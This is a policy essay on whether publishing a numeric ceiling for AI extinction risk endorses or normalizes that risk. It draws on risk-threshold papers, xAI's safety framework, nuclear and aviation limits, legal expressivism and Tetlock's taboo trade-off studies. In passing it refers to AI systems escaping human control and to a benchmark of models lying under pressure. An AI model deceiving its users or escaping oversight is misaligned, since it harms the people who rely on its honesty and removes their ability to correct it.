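# The objection that a published numeric tolerance legitimizes and normalizes extinction risk

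## What a numeric tolerance is and what the objection claims

A numeric tolerance is a published limit on the probability of a harm over a given period. Regulators of aircraft, ships, nuclear plants and rockets have set such limits for decades. Some researchers now want governments, or the companies that build the most capable AI models, to publish the highest probability of disaster they will accept. These disasters range from attacks on critical infrastructure to human extinction, which some AI researchers fear could result from a system that escapes human control.

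Objectors hold that publishing a highest acceptable chance of human extinction endorses the risk below it, gives developers permission to impose that risk, and sets a starting point from which the limit will rise. They fear normalization, the process by which people come to treat a once-shocking risk as ordinary. This objection has little to do with whether anyone can calculate the number.

A numeric tolerance sets a ceiling on risk, but the ceiling means little until the statement around it specifies what it covers. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss which scenarios count, over what time, in what territory, and through what chain of causes. They also ask whether the number should cover the total risk or only the marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to a baseline such as the models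 already on the market. They usually prefer the marginal figure for harms that exist anyway, like cyberattacks. The total is the natural measure for an AI that escapes human control, because that is a new source of harm.

### Estimates, capability thresholds and test scores

"I think there is a 10% chance that AI wipes us out" is a risk estimate. Employees of AI companies have publicly offered similar figures. The speaker makes no claim about whether 10% is acceptable, and two people can agree on the figure while one wants to halt all development and the other thinks the gamble is worth taking. An estimate and a ceiling can each exist without the other, but a regulator needs both to make a decision, because it acts on how they compare.

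A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers extra safeguards. Most published company policies use such thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind, for example, has a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of an AI research team. The July 2025 version of Meta's policy called for stopping development once a model could uniquely enable a complete catastrophic scenario. Neither threshold includes a probability of harm. That probability also depends on other factors, and Koessler and colleagues mention the number and willingness of malicious actors and how well society has prepared. Two capability thresholds in the same policy can therefore correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone having chosen the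 difference.

A limit on test scores is easier to mistake for a numeric tolerance, since it contains a number and a maximum. The clearest case comes from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Its framework of 30 December 2025 set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. It also had to give dishonest answers less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. Both limits were already in the company's August 2025 framework.

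These are ceilings on behaviour in a test. A model that answered 4% of restricted queries would pass, yet a user who rephrased the same request twenty times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer if each attempt were independent. The score doesn't measure how many users would do this or what they could do with an answer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, noted in a comparison of company frameworks that xAI had connected neither limit to a specific threat scenario or safeguard. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the limits near-meaningless, arguing that compliance is little evidence of safety. The critic also pointed out that xAI had played down one coding model's MASK results by citing its narrow use, though the limit had no exception for narrow use.

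The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 drops both limits and does not name MASK, though xAI still runs the test and includes results in its August *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The framework commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of harm and to proceeding only if the risk is "acceptable", with a margin of safety, but it gives no number for acceptable risk. xAI's earlier policy looked closer to a numeric tolerance than any other developer's, but it never contained one.

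### Two ceilings from other fields

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues cite both as models of what a risk threshold looks like.

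Many industries require operators whose risk falls between the two UK numbers to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A risk in this band is tolerable, meaning that people put up with it for a benefit but keep trying to reduce it, whereas an acceptable risk needs no further effort. This distinction matters for the objection because a single published ceiling, with no band beneath it, leaves readers to guess whether the publisher meant tolerable or acceptable.

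The aviation figure of one in a billion is per flight hour, while the one-in-a-million figure is per year. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year would fly 8,760 hours, so one in a billion an hour comes to about 1 in 114,000 a year. That is nearly nine times looser than one in a million a year, though the aviation figure looks a thousand times stricter.

Extinction differs from both cases because it can happen only once, and nobody would be left afterward to revise the limit. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year and one type of failure occurred exactly at the aviation ceiling, that failure could be expected about once in twenty years. Investigators would study the wreck, engineers would change the part, and other aircraft would keep flying. Over enough hours, the regulator would find out whether the ceiling held. A limit on extinction risk can't be checked this way. Suppose the limit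 were one in a million a year and the true probability were 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. Humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving a century, and people at the end of it would have no disaster on record to show that the limit had been exceeded.

The UK nuclear figures also concern the death of one person at a time. Regulators often set a separate, stricter standard for accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch nuclear rule, as Koessler and colleagues report it, allows ten deaths with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year and divides that probability by a hundred each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extended to the whole human population, the rule gives a ceiling of about 1 in 70 billion trillion a year, but it wasn't written for that scale, so the result shows little about the right ceiling. Even at 1,000 deaths, a scale regulators know well, ceilings range from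 one in a million to one in a hundred billion a year across industries and countries. Other fields supply no agreed figure that an extinction ceiling could copy.

### The units, worked once

With 8.3 billion people alive, a ceiling of one in a million a year on the probability of extinction allows 8,300 expected deaths a year. "Expected" here means an average over possible futures, in almost all of which nobody dies from extinction that year, while in a very few everybody does. Over a century, the same ceiling allows a total probability of about 1 in 10,000.

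Spread evenly, an estimated 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 10,000 times one in a million.

| Chance of extinction per year | Over ten years | Over a century | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 | 830,000 |
| 1 in 100 | just under 10% | 63% | 83 million |

An extinction ceiling of one in a million a year means that each person's yearly chance of dying from this cause can be as high as one in a million. The UK nuclear regulator's broadly acceptable region begins at the same level. The ceiling therefore looks modest when judged by the risk to a single person, but reckless when judged by how many people would die together, as under the Dutch rule. Much of the disagreement over whether a ceiling is shockingly high or needlessly low probably comes from this choice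 of measure, independently of any question about AI.

The public's total risk also depends on whether a ceiling applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each ran a separate risk just under one in a million a year, the public would bear a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. US launch regulators faced a smaller version of this problem. They once had a separate ceiling of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with one ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, roughly the sum of the old ceilings.

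### The case for a number

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, companies had begun to publish capability thresholds but apparently no limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Their paper set out why companies should have such limits. A risk threshold refers directly to harm to society, whereas a capability or an amount of computing power is only a proxy for it. A company could measure very different dangers in deaths or dollars and allocate its safety effort consistently across them, though the paper concedes that estimates alone would achieve this. A threshold also ties the estimate to a decision, so that a bad result has consequences. Setting it beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the result, that the result was acceptable. The company can still choose how to reduce the risk, so a regulator need not lock in safety measures that may soon be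 out of date.

Not all of these benefits require publication. A company could keep its ceiling private and still use it to allocate its safety budget. But a private ceiling protects much less against convenient reasoning after the fact, since outsiders could not tell whether the company had changed the number. The objection concerns published ceilings, so it targets roughly the part of the case that depends on outsiders being able to hold a company or government to its figure.

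Section 4.2 of the paper gives four arguments against risk thresholds. The main one is that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, because past incidents are few, expert judgment is a weak substitute, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Second, AI is a general-purpose technology, with effects nobody can fully foresee or fairly blame on its developer. Third, a threshold rewards companies for producing low estimates, which would come with an "added veneer of plausibility". Fourth, setting the threshold requires deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when little is certain.

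The objection that a published number legitimizes the risk is not among the four and does not appear elsewhere in the paper. The closest is the worry about a veneer of plausibility, but that concerns dishonest estimates, and the legitimization objection would apply even if the estimates were honest and the ceiling was met. The paper does contain the beginnings of a reply. Koessler and colleagues respond to the difficulty of choosing a level by arguing that companies already choose one implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model. They also call regulators the most legitimate actors to set thresholds, which addresses who should choose the number but not how choosing it affects public attitudes. They recommend that risk thresholds help companies set capability thresholds and inform decisions without determining them, until risk estimates become more reliable.

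*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, starts from a "risk tolerance", the level of risk a developer commits not to exceed. The developer then models, step by step, how harm could come about, and uses this to pair warning signs with required safeguards, so that once an AI model passes a given score on a dangerous task, its protections must reach a given strength. The tolerance and the warning score together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards. The sample tolerance is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It is meant only to illustrate the form and does not concern extinction, but it shows how large a number can be published as an example. Campos and colleagues say that regulators should, in principle, set the real figure through democratic processes,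 and that in the absence of regulation developers should set and document their own.

Others have also pressed for numbers, though they have rarely proposed one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the Future of Life Institute's summary, commits signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable systemic risk, but a measurable threshold need not be a probability. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones that refer to risk, but suggests no figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists setting risk criteria and deciding what risk to accept among the field's unsolved problems. Most developers publish no numeric tolerance.

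### Four claims in one objection

The best-known argument against thresholds is that no one can reliably estimate the probability of extinction. But even if a reliable method put the yearly probability of extinction from a given AI project at 0.8 in a million, the objector would still complain that a government had declared a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone to be within bounds. We can therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that someone can estimate the probability, and consider the objection on its own.

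The remaining objection conflates four different kinds of claim, any of which could be true while the other three are false. The endorsement claim is that publishing a ceiling expresses approval of the risk below it. The licence claim is that publishing a ceiling gives developers social permission to impose that risk. The anchoring claim is that the first number published draws later proposals closer to it. The drift claim is that a ceiling tends to rise once published.

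A published tolerance can endorse a risk without leading anyone else to accept it. For example, a government might publish a ceiling of one in a million a year and add that any risk below it is fine and needs no further work. The public is appalled, no developer dares to cite the figure, later committees ignore it, and it stays unchanged in the statute book for fifty years. Somebody who thinks it wrong to express approval of such a risk still has a complaint, because the complaint is about what the act of publishing means. Surveys of developers' behaviour would not settle it.

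The licence claim concerns social licence, the informal public consent to an activity that exists apart from legal permission. A published limit could create this consent even if the regulator said that it approved of no extinction risk and that the number only marked the point at which it would shut a laboratory down. The regulator might never change the number, and other countries might ignore it when choosing their own. Developers could still tell investors, neighbours and journalists that they were "within the limit", and opposition could fade. Drink-driving laws can work like this. A legislature that sets a blood-alcohol limit above zero need not approve of driving after two beers, but a driver may well drink up to the limit. Whether developers and the public would respond this way to an AI limit is an empirical question.

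A published number can anchor later proposals even if it is unofficial and nobody approves it or treats it as permission. For example, a think tank might print 1% a year as a worked example in a paper that condemns the risk. No developer cites it and no government adopts it, so no ceiling is in force that could rise. Two years later, three committees that would otherwise have proposed something near one in a million propose figures between 0.2% and 2%. Anchoring could equally help the cautious side, since a first published figure of one in a billion would pull later proposals down. The claim therefore counts against publication only if the first number will be higher than the ones people would otherwise have reached.

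Drift, finally, is the raising of a single limit over time, and its harm comes from the politics of revising that limit. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at one in a million. Whenever a new model comes close to it, ministers worry about foreign competitors and raise it, first to five in a million, then to twenty. They call each increase regrettable, the public opposes each one and continues to oppose the companies, and outside experts keep proposing their own figures, uninfluenced by the official one.

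The claim that a published tolerance anchors later proposals is also in tension with the claim that it drifts upwards. If a number keeps later proposals close to it, it should be hard to raise. An objector who makes both claims has to explain how they fit together, perhaps by supposing that each revision starts from the current ceiling and raises it slightly. That is possible, but it is a more specific prediction than either claim alone, and evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

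## Whether stating a limit endorses the risk below it

The endorsement claim is the only one of the four that makes no prediction about how developers, committees or the public will behave. An objector could set it out in three premises:

1. Public rules express attitudes as well as guiding conduct.
2. Publishing a ceiling on the probability of extinction expresses the attitude that the risk below it is acceptable.
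3. Expressing that attitude about extinction is wrong in itself, whatever follows.

If all of these claims hold, a government that publishes a ceiling does something wrong even if the ceiling makes everyone safer. Someone who drops the words "whatever follows" is objecting only that the statement will do damage, and evidence about the damage would settle that objection.

### Pesticide limits and the price of a life

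The argument is older than the debate about AI. In *Risk Society* (1992, first published in German in 1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck attacks acceptable levels, the maximum concentrations of toxins that regulators permit in air, water and food. His main example is a German decree on pesticide residues in food and tobacco. Beck argues that people should not poison one another at all, and complains that the decree forbids only complete poisoning. Whoever limits pollution, he writes, "has also concurred in it". He calls the limits "blank checks" for a little poisoning. Because anything under them counts as harmless, a producer who keeps to them has officially poisoned nobody.

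Much of Beck's chapter concerns bad science. Regulators infer safe human doses from animals, yet guinea pigs are thousands of times more sensitive than hamsters to TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso in Italy. Regulators also set limits substance by substance and ignore the total. Beck compares this to a gang of poisoners who each plead that they stayed under the permitted dose, and the comparison applies to AI if every developer gets a separate ceiling. Better limits would answer these criticisms, but the charge of concurring would still apply to a limit that rested on perfect knowledge and covered every source.

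Beck makes two admissions that weaken the charge that a limit endorses the risk below it. He allows that such limits may prevent the very worst, and he says that a society that permits toxins at all needs a decree to limit them. On his account, then, society makes the concession when it permits the toxin, and the decree only sets how much is allowed. A reader who agrees with Beck about pesticides has reason to want a ban, but has no reason to prefer unlimited pesticides to limited ones until there is one.

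The book's opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, comes closer to extinction. Beck discusses threats such as nuclear accidents, which outlast generations and which private insurers will not cover. He calls handling these threats in the normal terms of risk "a false but nevertheless very effective way of legitimizing them." He thinks it false because nobody can calculate such risks, and its effectiveness concerns what happens afterwards. Neither point bears on whether stating a limit endorses the risk below it. A smaller objection is that a government that limits extinction risk in the same units as debris from a rocket launch classes the end of humanity with industrial accidents. A person could object to that even if the arithmetic were right and the limit made nobody feel calmer.

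Steven Kelman, a public-policy scholar then on leave from Harvard at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected to a different use of numbers, cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in a common unit, usually dollars. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), he argued that putting a price on something can lower its perceived value. People protect some things by declaring that they are not for sale, which they can't do once those things have a price. Pricing also reopens settled questions. If a society keeps asking its members how much money would buy their vote, someone will eventually be tempted to sell. Kelman's best example is John Kennedy's promise that Americans would "pay any price" for liberty. Kelman thinks a promise to pay a high price would have failed to move listeners.

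A ceiling on extinction risk sets a maximum probability without stating what benefit would justify the risk, so it isn't a price. A regulator could keep the ceiling fixed however large the benefit grew. But the Kennedy example still applies. "We will never gamble with the survival of humanity" sounds far better than "we will gamble with it only at odds of a million to one", even if the second speaker runs the smaller risk.

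Kelman supports his claim about perceived value with anecdotes and turns of phrase, but it is a claim about effects on people, which experiments can test. His ethical point doesn't depend on that claim. He thinks citizens may want public decisions to show a reverence for life that their own daily choices often lack, and they could want that even if it changed no one's mind.

The magazine that published Kelman printed several replies in its next issue. DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objected that people who speak of a right to a safe workplace treat safety as all or nothing, so that only zero risk will satisfy them, when the hard decisions concern degrees of safety. The economist Robert Solow, who had once written in favour of treating some things as beyond price, called Kelman's article misleading. He argued that cost-benefit analysis compares a good thing with whatever people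 must give up to get it, and that a choice between hospital beds and preventive treatment trades lives against lives whether or not anyone counts in dollars.

Kelman also anticipated the reply that officials already put a value on life. If they adopt a safety rule that saves 100 lives at a cost of $1 billion, they value a life at $10 million or more "in effect", so they might as well say so. He answered that this number plays no part in the decision. Officials weigh the case and choose, and only afterwards does somebody divide the cost by the lives saved. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies already choose a level of risk implicitly. On Kelman's reasoning, the implicit level doesn't show that a company endorses that number, because nobody used it to decide. This clears the company of approving a particular probability of disaster, but leaves it open to criticism for releasing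 a model without asking what the probability was.

### What a rule expresses, and whose reading counts

Legal scholars call a theory expressive if it makes the rightness of a law depend partly on the attitudes or messages the law conveys. Adler rejected such theories in *Expressive theories of law*, published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2000. He accepted that a government's words can matter through their effects, since even a utilitarian who cares only about satisfying people's preferences will want officials to say whatever satisfies them best. But he denied that a law's meaning counts morally in its own right. Anderson and Pildes defended expressive theories in a reply with the same main title, published in the same journal that year.

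Anderson and Pildes define expression as the way an action or statement manifests a state of mind. People express an attitude through action when they act on the reasons the attitude gives them. Suppose one person doesn't visit their mother in hospital to avoid infecting her, and another doesn't visit theirs to avoid an unpleasant afternoon. Only the second person expresses callousness.

By this test, the number in a ceiling doesn't determine what its publisher expresses. Suppose one regulator decides to shut a laboratory down if its risk reaches one in a million, because it wants a limit that a company can't dispute. Another sets the same limit because it has concluded that below one in a million the profits are worth the danger and nobody need think about it again. Only the second regulator accepts the risk in the sense that the objector means.

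A committee can endorse a risk even if all its members are appalled by it. Anderson and Pildes argue that a group holds an attitude when its members jointly commit to expressing it as a body, whatever each feels privately. In their example, the members of a street association all dislike one resident but agree to keep personal dislikes out of its decisions, so the association itself is friendly to him. By the same reasoning, a panel accepts every risk under the ceiling if its members agree to treat those risks as settled, however frightened they are.

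A regulator and its critics will read the same ceiling differently, so it matters who decides what an act means. Anderson and Pildes argue that neither the person who acts nor the person on the receiving end settles the meaning. They describe a white hotel guest who hands his car keys to a Black man in a business suit, assuming he is the valet. The guest insults the man without meaning to. In *City of Memphis v. Greene*, the US Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose in a traffic barrier that closed off an all-white neighbourhood, although Black residents described the barrier as humiliating. Anderson and Pildes leave open whether the court decided that case correctly, but they endorse the principle that the targets' reactions are evidence of what an act means and do not settle it.

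Most people in a community can be wrong about what an act means. Men in American offices once routinely complimented female colleagues on their looks, and most people saw nothing wrong with it until feminists pointed out that men did not treat one another this way at work. On this view, an act's meaning depends on how it fits with the community's history and other practices. People may not have noticed the meaning yet, but they must be able to recognize it if they look hard enough.

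A regulator can't cancel an endorsement by adding a sentence to deny it, and outrage alone doesn't prove that the regulator has endorsed anything. How limits already work in practice matters more. In British nuclear regulation, for example, operators have long had a duty to keep reducing a risk that already meets the limit, so people used to that system would naturally read an official ceiling on AI risk as the top of a range in which the same duty applies. People who mostly encounter limits as permissions would read the ceiling as permission.

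Adler answered in *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism* that the two sides had mostly talked past each other. He pointed out that his criticism covered only theories about the linguistic meaning of laws, roughly the kind of meaning a sentence has. Anderson and Pildes were concerned with attitudes that an act can reveal without stating them, as a shoplifter's furtive glances reveal an intention the shoplifter wants to hide.

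A developer that publishes an extinction ceiling can express an attitude toward the risk below it through both its words and its conduct, and the two may conflict. It might write that it regards no risk of extinction as acceptable, then spend nothing on lowering the risk once its estimate falls under the ceiling. Its conduct would then endorse the risk despite its statement. The premise that public rules express attitudes holds up well if it means expression through conduct. But on that reading, the objector cannot infer the developer's attitude from the existence of a number alone.

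### Tolerating a risk and approving of it

The objection holds only if setting a limit expresses acceptance of the risk below it, and safety regulators have worked for decades to avoid expressing acceptance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversaw nuclear sites at the time, published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. *The Tolerability of Risk* states that tolerability does not mean acceptability. It defines tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, with confidence that someone is properly controlling it. People who tolerate a risk in this sense do not treat it as negligible. They keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

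A woman who tolerates her neighbour's drumming objects to it but puts up with it to keep the peace in the building, and she will suggest moving it to the garage as soon as that is vacant. If she liked the drumming, or had stopped hearing it, nobody would say that she tolerated it. A regulator that keeps lowering the risk it permits objects to that risk in the same way.

In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguished between accepting a risk and accepting the deaths it may cause. The Commission said it would never regard a death caused by a nuclear plant as routine or permissible, and that it was discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths". It added that conduct posing an acceptable risk at one moment can cause an unacceptable death a moment later, as in driving, swimming or flying.

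The objection is that a published limit endorses the risk below it. The British Health and Safety Executive contradicts this by distinguishing tolerable risk from acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not, because it openly calls the risk below its limit acceptable and refuses only to accept the deaths, which the objector need not have mentioned. A government that used the Commission's language for an extinction ceiling would therefore grant the objector's premise, whereas one that used the Executive's language, along with its duty to reduce the risk, would deny it.

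The British scheme only partly answers the objection, because the regulator stops routinely pressing for improvement once a risk falls into the broadly acceptable region. A ceiling could sit at the top of the tolerable band, where toleration ends, or at the bottom, where acceptance begins, and the number alone doesn't show which. Some wording suggests acceptance, as the objector expects. xAI, for example, called its limits on test scores "risk acceptance criteria".

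### A speed limit, a discharge cap and deaths in custody

When a town sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, its councillors know that people will die in collisions at legal speeds, yet hardly anyone takes the road sign as approval of those deaths. The number on the sign is a speed, and most of the people whom traffic endangers also use it to get around. Drivers who keep to the limit must still take care, and one who kills a child at 28 miles an hour while looking at a phone cannot use the speed as a defence.

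Suppose an environmental agency lets a factory release up to five kilograms of a toxic metal into a river each day. The release is itself harmful, and people downstream bear the harm for the benefit of the factory's owners and customers. This makes it more plausible to read the limit as endorsing the releases below it. That reading is stronger still if the permit requires nothing else, since a factory that releases 4.9 kilograms has then done everything required of it. It is weaker if the agency also requires the factory to install better filters as they become available, and lowers the cap when they do.

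Suppose a police force announces that it regards up to ten deaths a year in its cells as tolerable. The announcement is appalling even though the force chose the careful word "tolerable".

Changing the details one at a time helps to show why. If the force published a rate, such as one death in 20,000 detentions, the statement would sound more clinical but not much better, so the offence doesn't come only from stating a number of deaths. If an outside inspectorate published the same rate as the point at which it would take over the cells, and every death below that rate still led to a full inquiry, most of the shock would disappear. A hospital can publish its expected death rate for heart surgery without causing offence, because the patients were already ill, agreed to the operation and stood to gain from it.

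The original announcement is so bad because the force grants itself an allowance. It holds people who cannot leave and owes each of them protection. Some deaths in cells come from neglect or violence by its own officers, so the allowance covers its own wrongdoing. The announcement also suggests that the force will treat up to ten deaths as normal and worry only if there are more.

An extinction ceiling has little in common with the speed limit, because it applies to a harm rather than a way of behaving, and most of the people at risk take no part in building the technology. Like the detainees, they can't opt out. Whether the rest of the custody case applies depends on who publishes the number. A regulator that sets a ceiling for companies is like the environmental agency or the outside inspectorate. A company that sets its own ceiling is closer to the police force, because it creates the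 risk, profits from it and could stop. The endorsement claim is therefore stronger against the self-set tolerances that Campos and colleagues recommend as a fallback than against the regulator's figure they prefer.

One difference favours the extinction ceiling. The police force expects to use some of its allowance, so its number is partly a forecast of real deaths. If the yearly risk of extinction were exactly one in a million, it is almost certain that nobody would die of it in this century or the next.

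### When there is only one possible death toll

That difference bears on the American regulator's separation of acceptable risks from acceptable deaths, which people have long suspected is wordplay. Suppose a pollutant gave everyone alive a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. It would kill about 8,300 people annually, and in most years the toll would be within a couple of hundred of that. A regulator who accepted the risk would be accepting thousands of deaths, though it could not name the victims in advance. A one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction has the same expected toll, but either everyone dies or no one does, so a regulator who accepted it would not be accepting any deaths that it could confidently predict. In this respect the Commission's distinction fits extinction better than it fits pollution.

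The distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it is harder to maintain for extinction, because a government has to show the difference through its conduct. After a fatal accident at a power plant, a regulator can show that it did not accept the death by sending investigators, closing similar reactors until their operators fix the fault, and rewriting its rules. Nobody could do any of this after an extinction. A government would have to show beforehand that it merely tolerates the risk, while the estimate is below the limit and pressure to act is weakest. It could, for example, pay for work that lowers the risk further, or treat a model's brief escape from control as seriously as an aviation authority treats a crash. If it does nothing of the kind, then by Anderson and Pildes's test it has accepted the risk, however it words the announcement.

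The British definition has a separate problem when applied to extinction. It describes a willingness to live with a risk in order to secure certain benefits, so it matters who is willing. For a power station, a national government can claim to answer for the people who will use the electricity and live near the reactor. No government can answer for the whole world, and people who are never born because of extinction would receive none of the benefits. A government that tolerates a risk to its own citizens may have their consent through elections, but tolerating the same risk to everyone else can still show disregard for them, even if the government reduces the risk every year.

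### Whether the statement is wrong in itself

Even if a company publishes only a risk ceiling for itself, calls the risk below it acceptable, and makes no effort to go lower, the objector still has to show that expressing this attitude is wrong "whatever follows".

Adler holds that expression never matters for its own sake. Koppelman (2001) illustrates this view in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism* with a story about a king, Rex, whose laws stamp "BLACK" or "JEW" on people's papers and fine them for walking in the park. None of Rex's subjects shares his views. They laugh at him, and a private fund repays every fine and compensates for any distress. Adler's view implies that the victims have nothing left to complain about, because an insulting law does harm only if it damages people's self-respect, their standing or their access to good things, and Rex's laws do none of this.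 Adler reached his position after examining utilitarianism, other theories that judge acts by their results, theories of duties and rights, and specifically political theories, and finding that expression did not matter for its own sake in any of them.

Koppelman replies that Adler left out a tradition, running from Rousseau to Hegel, in which the wish to be recognized by others is basic to human beings. He recalls a story that Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the US Supreme Court, liked to tell about tourists who took him for the lift operator. Marshall played along and enjoyed it. Koppelman thinks the tourists wronged him anyway, and that the wrong was complete before it had any consequences.

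Kelman gives an example that involves no insult. On an Arctic expedition, a man promises a dying friend that he will return to the spot in ten years and light a candle. He has told nobody about the promise, and breaking it would have no effect on anyone. A reader who thinks he should make the journey already believes that some acts matter apart from their results.

Koppelman's argument applies fairly easily to AI. A developer who announces that it will run a small chance of killing you, without asking you, treats your life as its own to risk. That is insulting even if you are never harmed. But the insult lies in running the risk. Anderson and Pildes give the example of neighbours who toss beer bottles onto your lawn. The bottles would be just as ugly if the wind had blown them there, but by throwing them the neighbours express disregard for you. A developer who imposes the same risk without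 publishing a figure shows the same disregard. Publishing the figure may add to the offence, as boasting about the bottles would, and a government permit adds the authority of the state, but imposing the risk is insulting without either.

The theory behind the claim also does not support the phrase "whatever follows." Anderson and Pildes say that nobody can express proper concern for people while ignoring what happens to them. A government would fail their standard if it knew that publishing a ceiling would halve the danger but withheld the ceiling because the number sounded callous. Kelman, too, treats duties and rights, including the promotion of happiness, as presumptions to weigh against one another. So even if he is right that some statements are wrong apart from their effects, a large enough reduction in the chance of extinction could justify making one.

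Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar sympathetic to expressive theories of law, goes further. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), he argues that legislators should not enact a noble-sounding statement if it produces bad results. He also considers the complaint that governments imply clean air is an ordinary good with a price when they let companies trade pollution permits. In a passage that Adler quotes, he doubts that this is a good objection if trading could provide the same protection for billions of dollars less. An objector to extinction ceilings could answer that survival matters more than clean air. It does, but that makes actually reducing the risk more valuable, as well as making a callous statement about it more offensive.

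Beck's charge that whoever limits pollution also concurs in it fits a limit that lets the polluter carry on much as before, but not every limit does that. If the chance of extinction really is 10% over ten years, a government that published a ceiling of one in a million a year would be telling developers to make their work about 10,000 times safer or stop. It would be odd to call that approval of what they are doing.

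The remaining objection is strong against a ceiling that a developer sets for itself, near the level of risk it already imposes, with no duty to go lower. It is weak against a strict ceiling that a regulator imposes and keeps tightening. A person who finds even that ceiling wrong is objecting to letting anyone build a technology with some chance of killing everybody. That position may be right, but it is a case for a ban, and DeLong's point about zero risk would apply to it, because whoever enforced the ban would still have to decide how small a chance of extinction counts as none.

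## Whether numbers make people calmer about extinction

Publishing a numeric limit on extinction risk could change how people feel about risk below that limit, even if the limit doesn't endorse that risk. Objectors' fear that people will come to see the risk as normal is a prediction about how people will react, so evidence can count for or against it.

A regulator would first announce that it permits a yearly chance of extinction of up to one in a million. Then, every few months for years, some company would announce that its latest model was within the limit. The regulator's announcement could appall people because it shows that somebody has considered how much risk of killing everyone to allow. The companies' announcements could still soothe the same people by suggesting that everything is in order.

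### A hospital director and a million dollars

Some of the best evidence on the first reaction comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies what happens when someone weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against an ordinary good, such as money. He calls this a taboo trade-off. In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), 228 people read a story about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver, but the transplant will cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. The researchers varied whether Robert decided quickly and easily or only after much thought, and whether he saved the boy or kept the money for the hospital. Participants rated the decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers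 combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

Readers judged Robert more harshly when he kept the money (an average score of 5.41) than when he saved Johnny (2.45). When he did save Johnny, they judged him more harshly if he had thought about it for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided at once (1.51), even though the boy lived in both stories.

Other participants read a version without money, in which Robert has one liver and must choose between two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because it sets one sacred value against another. In this version, participants judged Robert less harshly when he struggled over the choice for a long time (3.18) than when he found it easy (4.37). Which boy he saved made almost no difference.

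An earlier experiment in the same paper measured what people do after thinking about such trades. The researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them to judge five ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and nine forbidden ones, including votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. The forbidden trades scored 4.48 for outrage against 2.68 for the ordinary ones, though the libertarians in the sample, only twelve students, hardly minded them. The students could also offer to help fight an invented ballot proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had just judged the forbidden trades (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7) than if the offer came first (4.35 and 4.48). Thinking about the forbidden trades made them defend the norm more strongly, which is the opposite of normalization, but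 the experiment covered only the next few minutes and normalization is supposed to take years.

A published ceiling shows that somebody deliberated. If the public sees the choice as lives against company profits, a regulator that spends two years consulting on the right figure resembles the version of Robert who had to think about his decision, and a more careful process may make it look worse. But if the public sees lives on both sides, perhaps because advanced AI might also cure diseases, the same two years would count in the regulator's favour.

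This gives people who want to build the technology a reason to present the choice the second way, and this may work. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once somebody redescribes it as tragic or routine. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, summarizes a related study in which 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoption rights, but opposition fell to 60% under softer conditions. Most opponents held firm, but about a third changed their position when the conditions changed.

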